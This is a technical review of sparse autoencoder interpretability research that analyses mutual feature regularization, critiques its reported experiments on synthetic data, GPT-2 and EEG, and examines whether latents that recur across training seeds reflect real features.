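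A more extreme case is a collapsed dictionary, C = {(1, 0), (1, 0)}, whose two latents point in the same direction. The last column of the table gives the average cosine when each direction can be matched with only one other.

| Dictionaries | MMCS, first to second | MMCS, second to first | Best one-to-one pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

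From C to A, the similarity is perfect and the penalty is zero, even though C lacks half of A's directions. The penalty formula uses each pair of SAEs only once and averages over the latents of the lower-numbered SAE. SAE 1 could collapse onto a single direction of SAE 2 without penalty, but SAE 2 would be penalized for collapsing onto a direction of SAE 1. Averaging the comparisons made both ways would remove this dependence on numbering and penalize a one-sided collapse. It still wouldn't penalize two SAEs that collapsed onto the same direction, which only the reconstruction term in the loss discourages.

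### How the penalty can cause a collapse

Whether the reconstruction term is strong enough depends on α. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and k = 1. One SAE has the correct dictionary A, which we hold fixed. The other has the correct first latent and a second latent of length 1 at an angle θ from (1, 0). Its dictionary starts as B, with θ ≈ 37°, and ideally θ would increase to 90°.

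The second SAE reconstructs (1, 0) exactly and (0, 1) with a squared error of cos²θ. If the penalty runs from the second SAE to A, its loss for θ below 45° is

½cos²θ + ½α(1 − cos θ)

The first term falls as θ increases. The second rises, because the latent's nearest neighbor in A is still (1, 0). The slope of the loss is sin θ · (α/2 − cos θ), so gradient descent increases θ only while cos θ is greater than α/2. There are three possible outcomes:

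- If α is below about 1.41, the latent gets past 45°. Its nearest neighbor is then (0, 1), and both terms move it to the correct direction.
- If α is between 1.41 and 2, the latent stops at an intermediate angle and represents a mixture.
- If α is 2 or more, the latent turns all the way to (1, 0) and duplicates the first one.

If the penalty instead runs from A to the second SAE, the second latent ends up at (0, 1) for any α, because the penalty then matches (0, 1) in A to the closest latent in the second SAE, which is the second latent. In this example, MFR can recover a feature or lose it depending on how the SAEs are numbered.

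Even the good outcomes depend on A's directions being correct. If A had a spurious direction in place of (0, 1), the penalty would pull the other SAE toward that direction instead. In actual training both dictionaries change, so each also moves toward the other's spurious directions.

### Setting α and the warmup

No single value of α suits every dataset, because multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies the reconstruction loss by 100 but doesn't change the cosines in the penalty. Marks and colleagues set α to 3 on synthetic data. On GPT-2 Small, they chose it so that the penalty and the reconstruction loss were equal at the start of training.

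Two random dictionaries of 3,072 directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions have an MMCS of about 0.13, so 1 − MMCS starts at about 0.87. For the penalty to match the initial reconstruction loss, α must be about 1.15 times that loss. α stays fixed while the reconstruction loss falls, so the penalty can dominate later in training unless the dictionaries have become similar by then.

In the two-latent example, the initial reconstruction loss is 0.32 and 1 − MMCS from B to A is 0.1, so the same rule gives an α of 3.2. Using this α at full strength from the first step would turn the second latent into a duplicate.

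The warmup reduces this risk. Over the first 100 steps, the weight follows a cosine curve from zero to its full value, in the usual form

α(t) = ½α(1 − cos(πt/100))

The GPT-2 run used 2 million tokens in batches of 500, which makes 4,000 steps, so the warmup was 2.5% of training. Marks and colleagues report that the warmup can keep latents from becoming too similar early on. It also let them use an α large enough to make the dictionaries converge later without raising the reconstruction loss.

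The example suggests why this works. If the weight starts near zero, the reconstruction loss can turn the second latent past 45° before the penalty becomes strong. From then on, the penalty pushes the latent in the right direction. In a large SAE, the nearest neighbors at the start are accidental, as the MMCS of 0.13 indicates, so a strong penalty at that point would pull thousands of latents toward chance matches. After some training on reconstruction, more of the matches reflect the data. Qiao and colleagues also increase their agreement weight gradually on three of their four image datasets, over the first 80 of 600 passes through the data.

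### One-to-one matching

A penalty could avoid one-sided collapse by allowing each latent only one partner. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define such a score for two dictionaries of n latents:

MCC(V, W) = (1/n) max_M Σ_{(i,j)∈M} |cos(vᵢ, wⱼ)|

Here M ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best pairing without trying every possibility. A and B have only two possible pairings. Pairing (0, 1) with (0.8, 0.6) gives an average of 0.8, and the other pairing gives 0.4, so the score is 0.8 whichever dictionary comes first. In the example with the angle θ, a penalty based on this pairing would move the second latent toward (0, 1) for any α. The absolute value, which MFR doesn't use in its cosines, counts opposite directions as a perfect match even though a latent with only positive activations can't replace its opposite.

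Marks and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to compare SAEs after training, but their penalty uses nearest neighbors. The choice makes little difference for measurement alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer Hungarian matching because many latents can share one nearest neighbor, but when they compared two SAEs trained separately on a small language model, the vast majority of latents had the same similarity under both methods. *Aligned Training* (2026) measures stability across seeds with nearest neighbors in one direction, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions and also reports one-to-one matches.

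This evidence doesn't show that nearest-neighbor matching is equally safe as a training objective. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs whose training didn't reward latents for sharing a nearest neighbor. MFR trains SAEs to increase MMCS directly, and gradient descent can do this by moving several latents toward the same partner. If MMCS is much higher than the one-to-one score for SAEs trained with MFR, latents are sharing partners.

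Speed is one reason to avoid Hungarian matching during training. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of latents, and it is harder to run in parallel than the matrix multiplication that MMCS requires. Recomputing the pairing only every few hundred steps would reduce the computation. Even with one-to-one matching, though, two dictionaries that have collapsed in the same way would still score 1.

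### What the extra SAEs cost

Each additional SAE requires a full training run. Marks and colleagues trained one SAE in about six minutes on synthetic data, and all ten SAEs for GPT-2 Small, five with MFR and five without, in about two hours on a single GPU. But they acknowledge that the compute required could become unmanageable for larger target networks, which can need very wide SAEs at many layers. Less of this compute is wasted if a researcher wants SAEs at several values of k anyway, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

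The penalty also adds computation. For two dictionaries of 3,072 latents in 768 dimensions, calculating all the cosines takes about 7 billion multiplications, about as many as an ordinary training step for one SAE with a batch size of 500. With five SAEs, this calculation is repeated for ten pairs. The number of multiplications per pair grows with the square of the dictionary's width, so wide SAEs need large batches or less frequent penalty updates to keep the penalty from taking up most of the computation.

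Song and colleagues object that MFR tries to correct dissimilar dictionaries without addressing what causes them. This objection is fair for the penalty but less so for the restart rule, which targets one suspected cause. They also argue that a suitable architecture and training setup can make separately trained SAEs consistent without any alignment penalty. If so, much of MFR's extra computation would be unnecessary.

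## What did the experiments on mutual feature regularization find?

Marks and colleagues tested mutual feature regularization (MFR) on synthetic data, activations from GPT-2 Small and electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity. On synthetic data, they report that MFR recovered more of the known features. The GPT-2 and EEG data have no known features to check against. On both, MFR improved reconstruction for SAEs with few active latents and worsened it for SAEs with many.

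### Agreement and true features in synthetic data

The synthetic data has 512 features in 256 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction, and each activation vector is a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The SAEs have 512 latents, one for each feature, and were trained on 100 million examples.

Marks and colleagues first trained two SAEs separately, without any penalty, to test whether latents that are similar across SAEs also tend to be similar to the true features. For each latent, they measured the cosine similarity to its match in the other SAE and to its match among the true features. These two similarities had a correlation of 0.625, so agreement between the SAEs accounted for about 39% (0.625²) of the variance in similarity to the true features. Agreement is therefore a useful but unreliable sign that a latent matches a true feature.

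The clearest exceptions were the 5 to 15 latents per SAE in the cluster that the restart rule targets. Chance doesn't explain why they matched across SAEs, because if the other SAE's 512 directions were random, a latent's best match among them would have a cosine of only about 0.19. Something common to both runs must have moved these latents toward the same wrong directions, but Marks and colleagues don't identify it.

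Restarting SAEs that had many inactive latents raised the correlation to 0.668, but this is weak evidence of an improvement. Even if all 1,024 latents in a pair of SAEs were independent observations, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

### A contradiction in the data recipe

The published description of the synthetic data contradicts itself. In the recipe, each example activates three features from one randomly chosen group out of 12. But the text gives 36 active features per example, which is the total for three features from every group. The SAEs used k = 36.

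These would be very different tests:

| | Three active features | 36 active features |
|---|---|---|
| k compared with the true number | 12 times too high | Correct |
| How often each feature is on | About 0.6% of examples | About 7% of examples |
| The same, when another feature in its group is on | About 4.8% | About 4.8% |

Features in the same group tend to occur together when three features are active, but tend slightly to exclude one another when 36 are active. The value of k also matters, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too high an L0 learned some incorrect latents. With three active features, MFR might therefore mainly be compensating for a badly chosen k. With 36, the SAEs had the correct size and sparsity, which nobody could arrange for a language model.

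The recipe also requires 12 groups of equal size, but 512 isn't divisible by 12. If the code rounds the group size down to 42, eight features never occur in the data, and an SAE with 512 latents has eight more than it needs. Like the latents in the misleading cluster, these extra latents would seldom fire and would resemble no true feature. Eight is also within the range of 5 to 15. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the latents in the cluster matched across SAEs or why their number depended on the starting weights. Marks and colleagues state that their code is public, so readers should be able to check which data they generated.

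### How much did the penalty contribute?

The penalty accounts for most of MFR's computation, but on the synthetic data, adding it to the restarts changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%.

The restarts select for good starting weights, which some ordinary runs have by luck. A fair baseline would therefore use the same selection by starting several SAEs, training each for 100 steps, and continuing only with one that has few inactive latents. A full run takes 10,000 steps, so each discarded start would add about 1% to the training steps. A researcher who cares only about reconstruction could probably get most of MFR's benefit on this data this way, without training a second SAE to the end.

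Marks and colleagues also used MMCS to compare the dictionaries directly with the true features, and report that MFR recovered more of them. This is the paper's most relevant result, because reconstruction loss doesn't show whether the penalty helps to recover features. However, they plot single runs and didn't test an SAE that had the penalty but no restarts. The result shows that MFR as a whole can work on this data, but how much the penalty contributed is uncertain.

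### Reconstruction on GPT-2 Small

For GPT-2 Small, the SAEs trained on outputs of the first MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a part of the network that processes each token separately). Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs separately as baselines and five together with MFR, each on 2 million tokens. These are the final reconstruction losses:

| k | Baseline | MFR | Change relative to baseline |
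|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | −17.5% |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | −10.4% |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | −4.9% |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | +1.8% |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | +8.6% |

The paper's abstract gives a larger maximum improvement, 21.21%. That figure is the difference between the baseline and MFR losses divided by the MFR loss, but a percentage reduction is normally relative to the starting value, here the baseline. Dividing by the baseline loss gives a maximum improvement of 17.5% and a mean improvement across the five SAEs of 4.5%, rather than 5.66%. The paper does divide by the baseline for its cross-entropy percentages, so the two sets of published percentages aren't comparable.

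The effect of MFR varies with k, and this variation matters more than the mean effect. Between k = 6 and k = 30, the baseline loss falls by 34%, but the MFR loss falls by only 14%. With MFR, the SAE with k = 30 reconstructs no better than the one with k = 24, even though it can use six more latents on every input. The penalty seems to make the five SAEs learn similar dictionaries, a compromise that helps those with few active latents and hurts those with many.

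The benefit at low k may come from training alongside SAEs with a higher k. Training pushes an SAE that can use only a few latents per input to merge correlated features, and this pressure is weaker at higher k. The penalty could therefore move the SAE with k = 6 toward better directions learned by the SAE with k = 30. If so, five SAEs that all had k = 6 might learn the same mixtures of features. Marks and colleagues didn't train such a group.

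It is also odd that adding a penalty lowered the reconstruction loss. The MFR and baseline SAEs have the same architecture, so a baseline SAE could in principle have learned any dictionary that an MFR SAE learned. The penalty can therefore only help training get closer to the lowest loss this architecture can reach. The baselines at k = 6, 12 and 18 stopped short of that loss, either because they needed more training or because they were stuck in a poor solution. If they needed more training, a longer run might remove MFR's advantage.

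Two million tokens is very little compared with the 50 million that *Aligned Training* used for its main experiments, or the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used. They also found that SAEs from different seeds overlap more as training continues, so a penalty on disagreement may have more to correct early in training than in a finished SAE.

### A network that barely predicts text

Marks and colleagues also replaced the layer's output with each SAE's reconstruction and measured GPT-2's cross-entropy, its error in predicting the next token, on 10,000 text sequences. The intact network has a cross-entropy of 3.12. With the layer's output set to zero, it is 132.27. The loss recovered scores in this table follow from those two values:

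| k | Cross-entropy, baseline | Cross-entropy, MFR | Loss recovered, baseline | Loss recovered, MFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.798 | 10.121 | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| 12 | 10.300 | 9.782 | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 18 | 9.742 | 9.367 | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| 24 | 10.505 | 10.136 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| 30 | 10.527 | 9.624 | 94.3% | 95.0% |

MFR lowers cross-entropy at every k, by an average of 5.45%, whereas the reconstruction results reverse at high k.

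But every SAE in the table, with or without MFR, nearly destroys the network's ability to predict text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a cross-entropy of ln 50,257, or 10.82. The baseline with k = 6 does almost exactly that badly. The intact network's cross-entropy of 3.12 is equivalent to choosing among about 23 equally likely tokens (e^3.12). With the best MFR SAE, that number rises to about 11,700.

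The loss recovered scores look good only because zeroing this layer is so harmful. A damaged network can give high probability to wrong answers, which can raise its cross-entropy far above that of uniform guessing. When zeroing the layer gives a cross-entropy of 132, uniform guessing scores 94.0%. If uniform guessing is the zero point instead, the baselines score between 0% and 14% and the MFR SAEs between 9% and 19%. On this scale, MFR's advantage is larger in percentage points, but all ten SAEs preserve little of what the network does.

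The short training run probably explains part of this failure. The architecture may also contribute, because these SAEs have no decoder bias. Most SAEs can store the average activation in that bias and use their latents for deviations from it. Without the bias, some of the k active latents have to reconstruct the average, which uses up a large share of them if k is 6.

Marks and colleagues interpret the lower cross-entropy as a sign that MFR SAEs preserve more information about their inputs, which is reasonable. But the claim that the SAEs' latents correspond to features is stronger, and SAEs that leave the network close to uniform guessing are poorly suited to testing it.

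Reconstruction loss and cross-entropy also rank the SAEs differently. The baseline with k = 30 has the lowest reconstruction loss of the ten SAEs and the second-highest cross-entropy. At this k, MFR increases the reconstruction loss by 8.6% and reduces the cross-entropy by 8.6%. This may be because the squared error comes mostly from parts of the activation that matter little to later layers, or because the cross-entropy results depend heavily on the particular training run.

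The results show some sign of such variation. An SAE with more active latents should usually preserve more of the network's behavior, but between k = 18 and k = 24 the cross-entropy rises by about 0.77 for both the baselines and MFR. The similar increases may have a common cause, such as similar starting weights, but they are larger than MFR's effect at four of the five values of k. MFR did better in all five comparisons, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if the comparisons were independent. However, the five MFR SAEs trained together, so a lucky start for one could have improved the others.

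### EEG recordings

The EEG experiment applies MFR to data that doesn't come from a neural network. Marks and colleagues chose EEG data because researchers have used SAEs to remove noise from EEG signals, a task that might also benefit from more accurate features. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on recordings from the Temple University Hospital EEG Corpus, with k between 12 and 60.

The effects were smaller than on GPT-2 but followed the same pattern. Reconstruction improved at k = 12, 24 and 36 and got worse at 48 and 60. The maximum improvement of 6.67% given in the abstract is again a percentage of the MFR loss. As a percentage of the baseline loss, the maximum is about 6.3% and the mean about 1.7%.

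Even these figures are more precise than the published data supports. The largest improvement is a reduction in loss from 0.32 to 0.30, and because both values are rounded to two decimal places, the actual improvement could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. These are also reconstruction losses, not comparisons with a clean signal, so they give little information about denoising.

Marks and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller because EEG data may not contain features in superposition, which MFR is designed to untangle. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the benefit reverses at high k on both datasets. A compromise among SAEs with different values of k would explain the reversal without assuming anything about superposition.

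### Did the dictionaries become more similar?

Marks and colleagues considered a related risk, that an SAE with a low k might become too similar to its partners with a higher k. They measured the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries) between decoder weight matrices. They found that the SAEs trained with MFR tended to be farther apart than the baselines, and concluded that excessive similarity wasn't a problem.

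This measure can't support that conclusion, because it compares latents by their position in each SAE, and the order of latents is arbitrary. For example, the dictionary {(1, 0), (0, 1)} and the same dictionary in reverse order contain the same directions, but the L2 distance between them is 2. The dictionary {(1, 0), (0.8, 0.6)} has a different second direction, yet its distance from the first dictionary is only about 0.9.

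MMCS could have been used to check whether MFR made the dictionaries agree, together with a one-to-one matching score to detect latents that share a partner. The paper reports neither for the GPT-2 or EEG SAEs, so it's unclear whether the dictionaries agreed more with MFR, or whether the changes in loss were related to agreement.

### Missing controls

The GPT-2 comparison lacks the simplest control, repeated training runs. It has only one MFR SAE and one baseline for each k. Marks and colleagues found on synthetic data that the outcome depends on the starting weights, so a difference of a few percent between single runs is hard to interpret. In later studies of stability, Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* compared three.

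The GPT-2 experiment also doesn't separate the effect of restarts from that of the penalty, or the effect of agreement from that of partners with a different k. A small factorial experiment could do both by giving every SAE the same k and comparing ordinary training, restarts alone, the penalty alone, and both together. Five repetitions with groups of five SAEs would require 100 SAEs. Training them at the original speed and length would take about 20 hours on a single GPU, but the runs would need to be longer, because 2 million tokens left every SAE close to useless as a replacement for the layer.

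For someone who wants only the SAE with k = 6, the fair comparison is a single baseline trained with equal compute, or about five times as long, on 10 million tokens. The baseline with k = 6 hadn't reached its lowest possible loss, so more training might well have reduced its loss as much as MFR did.

Finally, the GPT-2 experiment includes no direct test of whether the latents correspond to features. Marks and colleagues describe interpretability scoring in their background section, but their evidence on GPT-2 consists of reconstruction loss and cross-entropy. They could have checked whether latents had clear descriptions, or whether changing one latent had a specific effect on the network's predictions. Testing for absorption would be especially useful, because separately trained SAEs might share that error.

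The MFR results appear to have no published replication or peer review. Marks and colleagues posted the paper in November 2024 and revised it four days later. Later papers cite it without repeating its experiments. Paulo and Belrose, for instance, take its results as a hint that TopK SAEs from different seeds may not be similar enough by default, and measure that similarity themselves.

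## Is a feature that several autoencoders find more likely to be real?

Mutual feature regularization depends on an argument that researchers also use after training, when they trust the latents that recur across seeds and discount the rest:

1. The target network and its data determine which features exist, so every training run can find them.
2. Spurious latents come from accidents of a particular run, so they differ between seeds.
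3. A latent that several SAEs learn is therefore more likely to be a feature than one that only a single SAE learns.

The conclusion can hold even if the premises are only roughly true, because agreement between autoencoders is evidence that a latent is a feature whenever features recur more often than spurious latents do. A match multiplies the odds that the latent is a feature by the ratio of the two rates. If features recur 3.5 times as often, the odds rise by a factor of 3.5, and if the rates are equal, the odds don't change.

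Nobody can separately measure how often features and spurious latents recur on a language model, because that would require knowing which latents are features. Researchers can measure how often latents recur overall, then look for reasons why a feature might fail to recur or a spurious latent might recur.

### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They matched the two SAEs' latents one-to-one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, about 30% were shared.

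They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of recurring in each of the other SAEs, independently of the rest, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have no match. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%. But the two studies used different target networks, layers and dictionary sizes,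 and the 2026 test was easier to pass because it ignored encoder directions, so neither figure is a recurrence rate for SAEs in general.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They report a one-to-one matching score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, given suitable architectural choices. This score isn't directly comparable with a percentage of shared latents, because an average of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a match at 0.80, or that a third match perfectly and the rest fall just short of the 0.7 threshold.

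Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity, because findings about individual latents are hard to reproduce or build on if the latents disappear with a new seed. This argument holds whether or not shared latents are real. To support the stronger claim that they are real, Song and colleagues offer a synthetic test in which consistency tracked the recovery of known features. They also found that in SAEs trained on language models, latents that matched more closely across SAEs had more similar automatically generated descriptions. The second result shows that matched latents respond to similar text, which would also be true of two copies of the same spurious latent.

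### Why a feature might not recur

An SAE with fewer latents than the network has features must leave some out, and different runs may leave out different ones. Suppose that a network has 2,000 common features and 8,000 rare ones, and that the rare ones are all equally useful for reconstruction. An SAE with 4,000 latents learns the common features and a random quarter of the rare ones. Every latent then matches a real feature, but a rare feature learned in one run has only a 25% chance of appearing in another, and two runs share only 62.5% of their latents on average.

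In this example, an SAE with 2,000 latents would learn only the common features and share all of them with other runs. Widening the dictionary at first lowers the shared fraction, which returns to 100% only when the dictionary has room for every feature. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents. They also found that the latents that fire least often have no match in any other run, although some unmatched latents fire frequently. These results fit the example, but we would also expect them if wide SAEs filled their extra capacity with spurious latents.

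Some unmatched latents have clear descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had an interpretability score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Unmatched latents had lower scores on average, but a significant fraction scored well. SAEs on randomized networks can also produce latents with high scores, so a clear description doesn't prove that an unmatched latent is a feature. But discarding every unmatched latent would remove some of the most interpretable ones.

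Features can also fail to recur because the data doesn't determine a unique set of directions. Consider four latents along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and a second dictionary with these directions:

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space. But the cosine between any direction in one set and any direction in the other is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent counts as shared.

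Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between real SAEs is of this kind. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The decoder directions of unstable latents are concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and a classifier trained to recognize unstable latents in one SAE works almost as well on another. In a synthetic test, where the features were real by construction and confined to a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

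However, a high overlap between the subspaces from different runs is less surprising than it sounds. On GPT-2, the unstable directions have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length. The classifier result is more convincing because it shows that unstable latents occupy recognizably similar regions in different runs.

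Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this difference by turning off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but the unstable latents had a much smaller effect on explained variance and next-token prediction. Their descriptions are also more superficial. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Someone who wants to know what a network mostly does can reasonably ignore unstable latents. Ignoring them is riskier for someone looking for a rare behavior, since a rare feature may have little effect on average text but matter a great deal when it fires.

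### Errors that every run makes

Some spurious latents recur across runs because SAEs trained with the same loss share its biases. Changing the seed therefore doesn't protect against composed latents, absorption or hedging. Separately trained SAEs also shared the misleading cluster in MFR's synthetic data.

Agreement can increase under conditions that make these errors worse. The overlap between seeds grows with longer training, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work showing that absorption does too. They take this as evidence that absorption isn't the main cause of disagreement, which seems right, but it also means that agreement and absorption can rise together. The overlap was also higher when fewer latents could fire at once, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low an L0 turns latents into mixtures. Paulo and Belrose detected no absorption in their own SAEs, but researchers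 had mostly used the available measure on another part of the network. These findings are a reason to be cautious about relying on agreement, but they don't demonstrate that it fails.

Changing the seed tests only whether a latent depends on the seed. A researcher has to change the loss, the dictionary size and L0 as well to find out whether the latent depends on them.

### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

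Two SAEs can also agree because they started training from the same point. This possibility is central to a dispute over *archetypal SAEs*, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Archetypal SAE* to make SAEs for vision models more stable.

An ordinary SAE can place its decoder directions anywhere. An archetypal SAE restricts each one to a weighted average of real activation vectors. There are far too many activations to average over all of them, so Fel and colleagues first group them into clusters and use the cluster centers. In the relaxed version, the dictionary is

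D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is a cluster center, and each row of W contains nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The matrix Λ lets each direction differ from its weighted average of the centers by a limited distance. Training changes W and Λ but not C.

On DINOv2, a vision model, the average cosine similarity between matched latents from different runs was 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Explained variance was almost the same, at 89.5% for the TopK SAE and 89.3% for the archetypal one. Fel and colleagues attribute the improved stability to the archetypal constraint.

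*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the agreement between runs to their starting point. W starts as the identity matrix and Λ starts at zero, so each decoder direction is initially one of the cluster centers. If two runs use the same centers, their decoders are identical before training begins. The paper distinguishes *stability*, which is agreement at the end of training, from *stabilization*, in which runs that start apart converge. Runs that start with identical decoders can agree at the end of training without having converged.

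They tested this on DINOv2 and Pythia 160M by giving an ordinary SAE the same cluster centers as its starting directions. Distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing, so lower values mean more agreement:

| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: distance | Pythia: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
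| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared cluster centers | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed more across runs than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed better. In a separate experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. The distance, this time measured between nearest neighbors, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs with random starts, it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

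Brzozowski and Chung also identified a problem with the measurement. If the activations have a large mean, cluster centers all point partly in its direction, and this alone gives them high cosines with one another. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between centers to nearly zero, from 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2. *Archetypal SAE* describes a preprocessing step that would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung report that the public code lacks it.

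Fel and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. In one benchmark, they combined images of four objects into collages and tested whether each kind of object had its own latent. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE scored 0.81 and the archetypal SAE 0.95. This is a large improvement, because an SAE whose latents never fired would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the number of object types. In another benchmark, the archetypal dictionary contained directions much closer to those that an image classifier uses to recognize its classes.

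The critique also has limits that Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge. They tried one set of hyperparameters, one class of images and one layer of one language model. Their random-start experiment used 4,096 cluster centers, compared with 32,000 in Fel and colleagues' main experiments, which may have made the constraint tighter. Still, a shared start explains the stability scores better than the constraint does, because autoencoders that shared a start agreed more without the constraint than with it. It is still unclear whether the constraint helps to find features. The missing control is an ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centers and is tested on the two benchmarks, since the centers themselves may already lie close to object classes.

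Shared starting points can affect other comparisons too. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another group found good matches between SAEs on neighboring layers. Runs with different initial weights still aren't fully independent if they use the training data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose kept that order fixed, and Brzozowski and Chung's inspection of the code indicates that Song and colleagues did the same.

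### The most important latents can be the least shared

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the 50 most important latents in several language models recurred less reliably across autoencoders than other latents. This suggests that agreement is not a good sign of a real feature, because if it were, the latents with the greatest effect on the network should recur most reliably.

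They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on the middle layers of ten models. They measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording the increase in the model's next-token error. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The pattern was similar in four other models.

The cause is a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), which holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. It holds this much because language models often produce *massive activations*, unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, which help the model direct attention to particular tokens. The TopK rule does not push an SAE to represent PC1 with a single latent, even though PC1 is an excellent candidate for a recurring feature, since it is well defined and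 the network uses it.

Suppose that PC1 is the direction v, and u is any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can reconstruct an activation av with two latents:

d₁ = ½v + (√3/2)u

d₂ = ½v − (√3/2)u

If both latents fire at strength a, their u components cancel and the sum is exactly av. A second SAE can do the same by replacing u with u′, another direction perpendicular to v. If u and u′ are also perpendicular to each other, each latent in the first pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with each latent in the second. Both SAEs then reconstruct PC1 perfectly without sharing any latents.

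Delisle and Tan call latents of this kind *tiles*. Each model's SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents. At most 2.6% of an SAE's tiles recurred in another run, whereas the few latents that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred every time.

The example also suggests why tiles seem so important. Removing d₁ leaves a squared error of a², as much as removing PC1 entirely, and three quarters of that error is along u, where the original activation had no component. Delisle and Tan tested this on four models by removing only the part of each top-50 latent that lay outside PC1, which reproduced 88–100% of the average increase in next-token error. Removing a tile does damage largely because its partners' components outside PC1 no longer cancel.

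The result concerns the top of the ranking. Across all latents, importance and recurrence are weakly positively correlated, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more on average. The result also depends on how importance is defined. When Delisle and Tan measured importance by replacing a latent's activation with another nonzero value it had taken elsewhere, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia 1.4B's did. Two Gemma models, in which PC1 accounts for 70% and 78% of the variance, showed no reversal.

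### A small penalty that raises agreement

TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly. In the example, the two tiles have a total activation of 2a, while one latent along v needs only a. An L1 penalty, β‖z‖₁, therefore favors the single latent. Delisle and Tan added this penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and trained five seeds at each value of β:

| β | Top 50 shared | All latents shared | L0 | Unexplained variance outside PC1 |
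|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 13.87% |

Agreement among the most important latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. The loss was lower for one solution than for the others, and separate runs found that solution. The loss didn't reward agreement directly, since each SAE trained independently.

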